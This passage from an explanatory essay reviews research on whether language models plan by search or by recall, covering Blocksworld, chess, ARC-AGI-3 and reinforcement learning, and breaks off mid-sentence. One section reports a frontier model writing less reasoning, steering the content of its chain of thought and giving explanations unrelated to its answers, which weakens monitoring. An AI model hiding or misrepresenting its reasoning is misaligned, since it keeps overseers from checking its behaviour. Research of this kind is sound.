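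Other tasks reveal different faults in written searches. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if it follows the rules of the problem, reaches a solution and contains no unnecessary steps. A model that falls short of this is wandering. They give a formula for how wandering affects success. Suppose a problem requires d two-way decisions and has m solutions, and let q be the chance that the model does not overlook a branch at a decision. With plenty of time to search, the probability of finding a solution is

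1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time when d is 10, 38 per cent when d is 30 and 6 per cent when d is 50. A benchmark of ten-step problems would make such a model look almost perfect. The formula is optimistic because it treats the model's chances of overlooking each solution as independent. In practice, several solutions may share an early branch.

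Lu and colleagues gave reasoning models eight tasks with known solution procedures and required them to record their steps in a fixed format. One task was the 24 game, where the player makes 24 from four numbers. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, one answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, before it found a solution. QwQ-32B repeated the same few attempts about 90 times and ran out of tokens. When Claude had to summarize its attempts in another game, its summary included only a small part of them.

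In the main quantitative test, six models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items that included duplicates. All six, including OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, though the decline began later for the larger models.

Sampling should produce this kind of repetition. Four different items can be ordered in 24 ways, so a systematic search needs 24 attempts. Drawing orderings at random, with no memory of earlier draws, takes about 91 draws on average to produce them all, and more if some orderings are likelier than others. A reasoning model can look back at its earlier attempts, so it should do better, but the repetition suggests that it doesn't reliably keep track of them. An assistant planning the factory's savings would be doing the same if it kept proposing LED lighting under different names and left most of the possible plans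 unconsidered.

However, listing every ordering is partly clerical work, and a model that can run programs could write a few lines of code to do it. Good planners rarely list every option. They discard large groups of options at once, an ability that Lu and colleagues did not test in this task. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the results give little evidence of how far the collapse described by the formula has moved since then.

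Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, studied models' reasoning on difficult problems from high-school mathematics competitions, expert-level science questions, programming tasks and questions from a range of academic subjects. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, uses a language model to divide a long chain of thought into individual thoughts and assign each to a step of the solution. It then labels each thought as continuing the previous one, exploring an alternative, backtracking or checking, and arranges the thoughts in a tree. A second network learned to predict from the tree whether the final answer was correct. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Averaged over five reasoning models, predictions from the chain's length alone were right 69 per cent of the time, and predictions from the tree were right 75 per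 cent of the time.

Jiang and colleagues found that traces with wrong answers often branched too much or too little. Some tried many alternatives at one step, while others jumped to a much later step without any analysis in between. But hard problems may cause both heavy branching and wrong answers, so these patterns don't show that branching differently would have produced a better answer. They also found that badly organized reasoning, including guessing, sometimes ended in a correct answer, and that well-organized reasoning sometimes ended in a wrong one.

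The shape of a tree also depended on the model and the task. On the same mathematics problems, a classifier could distinguish a smaller DeepSeek model's trees from Grok-3-mini's with 93 per cent accuracy. The DeepSeek model backtracked repeatedly in mathematics, while Grok followed a simpler, straighter path. If two models can solve similar problems with such different amounts of written exploration, that amount is a poor measure of how much searching the problem required.

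### Models taught to write searches

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues had already shown in *Stream of Search* (2024) that a transformer can learn to write out a real search if its training data contain searches. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target. They ran simple search programs on many Countdown problems and recorded every attempt as text, including the dead ends. A small language model trained from scratch on these records solved about 51 per cent of new problems, compared with about 26 per cent for a model trained only on correct solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the model trained on searches also solved 36 per cent of the problems it had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

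The same year, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Searchformer, a transformer that learned from a classical search algorithm called A-star. A-star always extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the rest. The researchers first trained Searchformer to write out A-star's steps, then trained it on shorter searches that still led to an optimal solution. It found an optimal solution to 93.7 per cent of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than A-star.

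This second stage of training is also a step towards amortization, because the network learned to leave out part of the search that had produced its training data. Dualformer, a successor from late 2024, extended this approach by training on searches with parts removed at random. It found the best route in 97.6 per cent of new mazes when it wrote out its reasoning, and in 80 per cent when it gave the route immediately. A network trained only on solutions did so in 30 per cent, so training on written searches helped Dualformer even when it didn't write one out.

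A written search can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kambhampati and his colleagues trained transformers on mazes together with A-star's steps. Networks trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. The extra tokens may just have given the networks more computation before they answered. The experiment used small networks trained for one purpose, so it can't show that the reasoning of large models is equally irrelevant to their answers, and the deletion experiment in four-in-a-row suggests that it isn't. Still, text in the form of a search is weak evidence that the search produced the answer.

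### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the company's latest flagship model writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card treats this as a safety problem because developers use another model to read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's chains are often short, sometimes empty, and less informative than Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to a "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

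For planning, the most important question is whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from doing so, the model could still do far more tasks than earlier models could. Some of these tasks required it to answer immediately with a number, so it could not have reasoned within the answer instead. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

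Astra can also control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra had to answer a history question while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. This shows that the written reasoning can be irrelevant to the answer, but the question needed only a fact, so it doesn't show that Astra can plan without writing.

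OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning inside unrelated text. If a task requires written reasoning, the model apparently still has to write it in readable form. Much of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of reasoning of similar length, but it persisted in a few tests. In one of these, which used health questions, changing the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a seemingly unrelated explanation.

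These tests measured how well a reader can detect misbehaviour, not how Astra compares plans. But they show that researchers who study written reasoning are likely to see less of what the most capable models do.

### Search inside the network or recall

Astra may need much less written reasoning because it now searches inside the network. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern over reports that Astra is a looped transformer, like Huginn. The loops would give it more steps to compare options without writing. According to Fortune, several of the experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. TNW (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warning against a race caused by "confused reporting".

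A looped architecture isn't enough to show that a model searches for plans, because the network can use its extra steps for something else. OpenAI is fairly confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control grew during reinforcement learning, and it correlates with the ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning.

Alternatively, recall may have replaced some of the search. A model that worked through many problems at length during reinforcement learning may later recall how to solve a similar one and produce the solution directly, as Dualformer did with most of its mazes. People also use recall. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the four-in-a-row research by van Opheusden and colleagues, describes a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. Players who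 improved in the four-in-a-row experiments searched more deeply, but an expert may not need to search at all in a familiar position.

The two explanations can both be true of one model, and they can produce the same text. Suppose the factory's manager asks for a plan and the assistant recommends the slow dough without written reasoning. It may have used its activations to compare the plan with LED lighting, or it may have learned the plan during training, when a long written search and a simulator showed that it worked. Even a long chain of thought would not show which happened, because the model could have chosen the slow dough before it began to write and then produced a plausible comparison.

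Evidence beyond the written reasoning could separate the explanations. If the model searches internally, lowering its internal estimate of one plan's value should make it choose another, and a looped model should need more loops as the number of options or steps grows. If it recalls plans instead, its success should depend on how closely a problem resembles those it has trained on. Changing Astra's activations requires access to its weights, which OpenAI has not released, but anyone who can use the model can give it unfamiliar problems.

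## Tests on problems unlike those in human text

If a model recalls its plans, it should do badly on problems that look unlike its training data, including familiar problems in disguise. A system that searches works from the problem's rules, so renaming the terms should make little difference. A classical planner, a program that explores the states the rules allow until it reaches the goal, solves the same problems whatever the names are. Researchers have used this contrast to test language models on renamed puzzles, artificial chess positions and games without instructions.

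A model's score on these tests can be misleading about whether it searches, so the way it fails is often more informative than how often it fails. A model that searches can still fail because it misreads an unfamiliar rule or loses track of what its earlier steps have changed. A model can also succeed without searching if it recognizes the disguised problem or has learned a general method, just as a child who has learned long division can divide new numbers without comparing any options.

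### Blocksworld and its disguises

Blocksworld is the standard example. A robot hand rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *AlgoPilot* (2026) lists the four actions: picking a block up from the table, unstacking it from another block, putting it down and stacking it on another block. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle, but it replaces the usual words with others such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", so a model has to work out what each action does from its stated conditions and effects.

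Suppose block 1 is on block 4, block 4 is on block 2, and block 3 stands alone. The goal is to have block 2 on block 1 and block 4 on block 3. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, used this problem as a worked example for Gemini 3 Pro, both in its ordinary form and as an abstract puzzle about a graph. The solution takes six steps in every version:

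| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack 1 from 4 | Feast 1 from 4 | Detach node 1 from node 4 |
| Put down 1 | Succumb 1 | Attach node 1 to the root |
| Unstack 4 from 2 | Feast 4 from 2 | Detach node 4 from node 2 |
| Stack 4 on 3 | Overcome 4 from 3 | Attach node 4 to node 3 |
| Pick up 2 | Attack 2 | Detach node 2 from the root |
| Stack 2 on 1 | Overcome 2 from 1 | Attach node 2 to node 1 |

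The rules change in the same way. In Blocksworld, the hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. In the Mystery version, "attack" requires "province" and "planet" to be true of the object and "harmony" to be true.

Early language models did poorly even when the problems were not disguised. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on five ordinary planning puzzles. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 63.4 per cent of the problems, and Goebel and Zips could not tell whether the solutions came from reasoning or recall.

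In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test, which they have since extended to newer models. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight puzzles from a planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, whereas those in PlanBench, a common test for language models, have at most five. The researchers then made a second version of every problem, replacing all the names with random strings. A separate program checked every plan.

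| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | none |

GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version. Performance fell sharply for other older models, as Kambhampati's retrieval argument predicts, but only slightly for the newest model in the comparison. The classical planner ran on a single processor core with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, so the comparison with it covers results, not efficiency.

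Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, even with random names, it regularly identified four of the eight puzzles from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. It never identified the other four. Random names lowered its total by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it recognized and from 141 to 134 on those it didn't. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more on the second group. It did write much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so meaningful names evidently save it some work even when it can solve the problems without them.

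### A general method in place of search

Success on disguised problems is evidence that the model isn't recalling particular plans. But it doesn't show that the model compares plans, because a simple method solves every Blocksworld problem: put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did this, even when leaving part of a tower standing would have saved moves.

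The results for the other puzzles mostly fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best relative to the classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, on puzzles with repetitive solutions. In Spanner, for example, it solved all 45 problems, while the planner solved 30. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a problem unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 and the planner solved 22. Miconic, a puzzle about lifts, is an exception. It also has a simple method, which is to carry the passengers one at a time, yet Gemini solved 36 problems and the planner solved all 45. Plans for Miconic can be very long (GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps), which gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

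Bohnet and colleagues examined the recipe more closely. In most of their problems, each tower contained at most one block that the final tower needed. The shortest plan then has a length of

2 × (number of blocks covering the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

because each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target block after the first takes two actions to place. In one problem, seven blocks covered block 3 and three covered block 16, and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. The shortest plan took 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. The summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning lists the blocks above each target and then removes them in order.

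On the problems it solved, the model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. A search that compared alternative orders would normally need more reasoning per step as the number of towers grew. The constant rate suggests that the model followed a procedure and kept a record of the blocks as it went. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as a step-by-step simulation of the puzzle, though they can't rule out that the model merely repeated a pattern.

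They then put two target blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could interfere with the other. The model still solved about 58 per cent of the problems, but the share it solved with the fewest possible moves fell from 21 to 10 per cent, and its plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. A planner that compared whole plans would have had a chance to notice the savings. (The figure of 21 per cent is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that successful plans for the simpler problems were optimal, so its claims about optimality need some caution.)

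The recipe also worked on the graph puzzle, which has no blocks, towers or table. Gemini solved graph problems with dozens of target blocks, but it began to fail at about 90 and failed consistently above 150. This looks like a general kind of amortized planning, in which training has given the model a procedure for a whole class of problems and the model applies it even where the words are new. An assistant with such a procedure for energy audits could audit a type of factory that no consultant had ever visited, but it would still work through the usual list of measures and have no particular reason to arrive at the slow dough.

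### Rules and states

When models fail at disguised problems, they often break the rules. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in small Blocksworld problems and left everything else unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40 per cent with complete renaming. The model never refused, and the whole decline came from actions that were badly formed or against the rules at that point. A model that understood the rules but searched badly would more often have written legal plans that missed the goal.

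Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, found that 58.3 per cent of invalid plans break a rule with their first action. Across all the models' plans, an average of 3.55 actions came before the first illegal one, while the shortest correct plans averaged 9.47 actions. The researchers take this as a sign that the models do not keep track of the state, but the first action requires no tracking, because the prompt describes the starting position. A mistake there is more likely a misreading of the rules or of that description. In one of their examples, Gemma 4 26B began a plan by picking up a block that was not on the table. The rules have a separate action, unstacking, for lifting a block off another one, a distinction that everyday English does not make.

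Losing track matters more when a model has to act step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports 1,800 trials in which a hidden formal model checked every action. When the language model had to write the whole plan in advance, the best set-up solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks. When it had to act through tools, and one illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40 per cent.

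This gap is odd. Acting cannot be harder than planning in advance, because an agent with tools can read the description, write a complete plan as before, and then carry it out one action at a time. The agents evidently did not do this. They changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failed attempts ended with an illegal action. Since the same models could often plan the tasks in advance, their difficulty lay in how they worked as agents. The four models included older and cheaper ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the percentages do not show what the best current systems can do.

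Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models identified these as unsolvable in fewer than 10 per cent of trials. A complete search detects an impossible goal by running out of options. A planner that samples from human text has no such signal, because requests for plans in that text are nearly always followed by plans. If the bread factory's manager asked for savings that no combination of measures could achieve, the assistant would probably still produce a confident list.

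### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess positions can vary in familiarity while the rules stay fixed. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) assembled three groups of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. To create less familiar ones, a program played ten random legal moves for each side, and the researchers discarded any position already in the database. To create the least familiar ones, the program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, producing positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

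With little or no reasoning before the answer, Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal chess move in 0.2 per cent of familiar positions, 8.2 per cent of less familiar ones and 51.6 per cent of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17 and 72 per cent. Claude's figures include answers in the wrong notation, which made up 14.4 per cent of its total, but Gemini showed the same pattern with almost no such answers. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a model that had fully learned them and could read the board should not break them so much more often in unfamiliar positions.

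More reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's moves. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty of 1,000. When GPT-5 reasoned at a moderate level instead of a minimal one, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. Because the loss fell proportionally more in familiar positions, raising the ratio of random to familiar losses from 16 to 25, they suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers.

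That conclusion depends on using ratios. The largest absolute improvement came in the random positions, where memory should help least. Random positions are harder to play, since scattered pieces are often under attack and one mistake can lose a queen. Even for Leela Chess Zero, which searches and never made an illegal move, average losses ranged from 4 to 54 across the three groups, a factor of about 14. Some of GPT-5's decline therefore probably comes from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The researchers acknowledge they cannot fully separate the two, and they had no human players for comparison.

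GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position and 17,000 for a random one, as one would expect from a system that recalls what it can and works out the rest, much as people do. It still played the random positions poorly, losing the equivalent of a knight or a bishop per move on average. These results describe GPT-5 as it was in autumn 2025, and the study did not test Gemini or Claude with more reasoning.

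### Games without instructions

In Blocksworld and chess, the rules are in the prompt or the model has already learned them in training. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which a player must discover the rules by acting. The test consists of small games, each shown on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell, and receives no instructions or stated goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. They kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed every level at the first attempt.

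The score measures efficiency. If a person who does well on a level needs h actions and the model needs a, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the test stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions. Only moves in the game count. A model may consider any number of possibilities in its reasoning without penalty, so the score rewards thinking before acting but doesn't show whether the thinking compared several plans.

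When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 per cent for that model, and in September *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on the foundation's Standard harness. Arguments made that spring that language models cannot cope with truly new problems relied partly on the March score, which newer models exceeded within a few months.

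A harness is the program that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model sees, how much it retains from earlier turns, and what tools and advice it gets. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without that harness, which had evidently supplied a strategy that suited the first game but not the second. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, which makes their scores comparable. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with it and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The weights were the same, so many of the failures with the Standard harness probably came from losing or mishandling earlier observations, not from an inability to plan.

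Problems absent from human text may still appear in training data. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Those tests encode colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colour encoding. For the new test, the foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. This prevents a model from recalling the solution to a particular game, but the model could still have learned a general habit of exploring such games from thousands of artificial ones.

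### How human the plans are

Researchers can learn little from these tests about how much a model's plans differ from those people would propose. A person who solved the six-step Blocksworld problem would probably make the same six moves. To measure the difference, researchers have to compare what people and models do on the same task.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared human and model plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. To produce the human plans, experts marked the essential steps, a model turned these into sentences, and the researchers corrected them. Of the steps in the human plans, 60.6 per cent had an exact counterpart in the plans by GPT-5 nano, a small model. Another 29.5 per cent appeared as several smaller steps, 5.7 per cent appeared in part, and 4.2 per cent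 were missing.

In the other direction, 29.4 per cent of the model's steps had no human counterpart, and its plans averaged 5.51 steps, compared with 3.04 for the human plans. The extra steps were mostly redundant, such as an instruction to search again if the first search for a game guide found nothing suitable. The experts had marked only essential steps, so any such precaution counted as different. When the model wrote in a formal planning language, the share of unmatched steps fell to 15.4 per cent, so much of the difference was stylistic, with the model writing wordier versions of the human plans.

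However, website tasks offer little room for invention. The slow-dough plan requires seeing frozen bread, normally just stock awaiting delivery, as a way to store cold. Psychologists call the difficulty of seeing past an object's usual role functional fixedness. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks, and many never think of emptying the box and using it as a shelf. They do better if the box is already empty, because its usual role is less obvious. By contrast, the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested did worse when meaningful names were removed, which hid the usual roles of things. All of them solved fewer problems except GPT-3.5, which had solved none even with the names.

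The two results are compatible, because the rules of a planning puzzle list every action and all its effects, leaving nothing to discover about the objects. A model trained on human text may have learned people's fixed ideas about what bread is for, or its training text may describe so many uses for cold objects that those ideas constrain it less. A test to distinguish these possibilities would have to leave the unusual use unstated and then check that the resulting plan works.

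Models and people have more room to differ when they choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chooses one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, which has two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes contain clues to others. Nobody tells the player which potions to learn, and the game ends with a surprise test on all six.

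People explored the potions gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept brewing it, or performed surprisingly badly. Asking them to reason step by step, or to act like the students in the original experiment, helped only a little. Even Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, did not match the human pattern. The game had no stated purpose, so repeating a success was a defensible way to play, and the models might have explored more if asked to. But they differed from people by trying fewer things, whereas a search for exotic plans would require trying more.

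Repeated runs of the same model were also very similar. If the factory's assistant behaves the same way, a program that requests fifty plans and picks the best has little variety to choose from. Reinforcement learning may cause some of this similarity, since it can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans* summarizes work in which Caroline Wang and colleagues had four language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared them with people who had played the same opponents. They used an automated method to evolve a short piece of code that predicted each player's next move. The code for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 was almost interchangeable. When predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three versions scored 0.507, 0.507 and 0.506, while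 the code for people scored 0.476.

In rock-paper-scissors, the three models seemed to follow patterns over the previous one or two moves, whereas people seemed to count only how often the opponent had made each move. The models were therefore more systematic than people, and in similar ways. The game is very different from running a bakery, but if the similarity extends to plans, a manager who consults assistants from two companies may get the same opinion from both, and it might be one that no human consultant would have given.

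## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may be one reason why different models resemble each other, and it clearly makes them better at problems with checkable answers. To find out what else it changes, researchers compare a model before and after this training. Giving both versions many attempts at the same problems tests Byrnes's claim that the training mostly favours behaviour a model already has. Most of these comparisons use mathematics problems and report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

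### One group of answers

Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, often eight, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares the reward rᵢ of each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

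The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, because checking the final result doesn't show which tokens made the difference.

| Correct answers in a group of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
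| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one of eight answers is correct, training strongly reinforces it. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal, even if one answer came close.

This happens often with hard problems. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, 43 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. With a success rate of 1 per cent, the figure is 92 per cent, and with 0.2 per cent it is 98 per cent. If only a plan as rare as the slow dough earned a reward, almost every group would contain only failures.

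### A higher pass@1 and a lower pass@256

Training can make a model better at the first attempt and worse over many. Suppose that a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.05 per cent. The average over the two problems is then:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
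|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 40.0% | 57.3% | 96.2% |
| After training | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but the base model is more likely to be right at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers call this reversal pass@k inversion.

The second problem gets harder, according to Zhou, because real training uses only a few samples per problem and the same weights for all problems. Updates on easier problems make the model more confident in general, and a rare correct approach to a hard problem can become less likely before any group includes it. Groups without a success don't explain the change, since they produce no update. The reweighting formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning doesn't explain it either, because that formula makes correct answers to a problem more probable whenever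 the base model can produce them at all.

On this account, the losses should fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves but would probably solve within a few hundred attempts. Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with a modified version of GRPO. If the base model failed a problem in all eight sampled answers, training did not use the rewards for that problem and only penalized the model for moving away from the base model. Over three training runs, the modified version had a higher pass@1 than ordinary GRPO and solved more problems at large k. It kept some rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost. Zhou adds that the method protects solutions the base model already has but cannot add new ones.

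Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are often unavoidable. In Liu's model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, using strategy j with probability wⱼ. If that strategy solves problem x with probability q(x, j), the chance of success on the problem is

p(x) = Σ wⱼ · q(x, j)

Training multiplies each wⱼ by a factor that grows with the strategy's average success over all problems, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an energy audit is the only strategy that works for nine factories in ten, and changing the product is the only one that works for the tenth, the bakery. Training moves probability towards audits, so the bakery's chance of a good plan falls. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any rise in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. This loss disappears if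 some strategy is nearly as good on every problem as the specialist strategy for that problem, since it can take over the specialists' probability without lowering the chance of success on any problem.

The theorem is correct about Liu's model, but language models differ from it in two ways. Training can make them better at carrying out a strategy, whereas Liu's q(x, j) never changes. They can also learn to use different strategies for different problems, while Liu's model uses the same mixture for all of them. For example, an assistant could learn to recommend audits to most factories and a new dough to bakeries, which would improve its plans for both. Liu's broader conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve therefore follows partly from these assumptions.

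### The case for sharpening

The debate largely began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared base models with their trained versions across several algorithms, model families and types of task. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, reasoning that the base model could already produce.

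Pass@k at large k measures reasoning imperfectly because it also counts lucky guesses. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get 23 per cent of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the base models' successes at large k may therefore come from bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number.

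*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 school-level problems from the GSM8K test that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model had failed these problems when it always chose its most likely token. When 64 answers to each problem were sampled from it instead, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5 per cent per attempt. The result shows that training made these answers more reliable, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

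In another experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement was in how the model presented its answers. They scored a similar small model twice, once requiring the prescribed answer format and once ignoring it. A short period of reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent and changed the lenient score much less. The internal features that grew stronger represented things like arithmetic operators and breaks between steps. When the researchers strengthened those features in the base model without training it, the strict score rose to 19.2 per cent.

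Random rewards have produced similar gains. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards unrelated to its answers, and its scores on mathematics tests rose. They reason that the answers a model gives most often also receive the most accidental reward. This helps only if those answers are good. The same training lowered the GSM8K score of another open model, OLMo 3, from 86 to about 32 per cent.

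Sharpening also works without any training, which supports the same conclusion. Karan and Du, whose method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, reported results close to those of GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave a slightly different account in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, concluding that base models already have skills such as backtracking and checking, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them.

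### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of these explanations on the same model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, with GRPO on mathematics problems. Their main test consisted of 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. The researchers then intervened on the base model as it wrote, and measured the share of this gain that each intervention recovered:

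recovery = (pass@1 with the intervention − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00)

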